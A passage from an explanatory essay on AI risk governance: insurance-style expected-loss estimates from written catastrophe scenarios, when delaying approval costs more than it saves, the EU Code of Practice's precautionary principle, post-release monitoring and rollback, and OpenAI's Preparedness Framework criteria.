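In the underlying mathematical model, catastrophes arrive at random and vary in size. A simple version multiplies each scenario's estimated frequency by its estimated cost. Suppose the underwriters expect one scenario to happen about once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, and another to happen once in 1,000 years and cost $500 billion. The expected losses are $200 million and $500 million a year, so the rarer disaster deserves more attention.

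Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent. This is sensible, because someone who spends a month on a vivid story may well come to believe it. They also want the stories to include plenty of causes and details. An underwriter can do more with an account of which safeguard failed and why than with a warning that AI might disrupt the economy.

Underwriters normally rely on past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes, so two competent underwriters' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred. The total also omits any scenario that nobody writes, so an estimate that looks complete could be much too low. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove this kind of uncertainty. The method still improves on leaving out every disaster that hasn't happened before, and the scenarios may lead evaluators to build tests they would not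 otherwise have thought of.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

Regulators who demanded proof that a product contained no unidentified hazard would have to reject every product, including the older ones people would use instead. Even requiring another year of testing can do more harm than good. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new drug has a hidden fault that would kill 10,000 people, and another year of trials would have a 40 per cent chance of finding it. The trials would save 200 lives on average (0.05 × 0.4 × 10,000). If the drug would save 300 lives in that year, delaying approval would lead to 100 more deaths on average than approving it now.

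The case for delay depends heavily on how likely the extra tests are to find the fault. If the chance were 1 per cent, the same year of trials would save only 5 lives on average. A delay is much easier to defend if researchers use it to try a different kind of test or to follow people for longer.

Signatories to the Code of Practice recognise that the precautionary principle is important where the science doesn't allow a complete assessment. The only specific consequence is that they should consider where current trends are leading when they identify risks. The Code contains no instruction to hold back a model because it might have an unidentified problem.

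The main objection to relying on monitoring is that somebody has to be harmed first. This is tolerable when the harm is limited and the company can stop it. OpenAI, for example, restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep their copies, so recalling the model under the Code would achieve little. The Code suggests not making the weights public at first, which keeps withdrawal possible for a while.

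One of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to prepare for in advance is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). That is a sensible way to divide the work, since monitoring can deal with many slower and reversible harms. But the risk must also be plausible and measurable, so OpenAI would not prepare in advance for an irreversible harm that nobody has thought of, and monitoring would find it too late.
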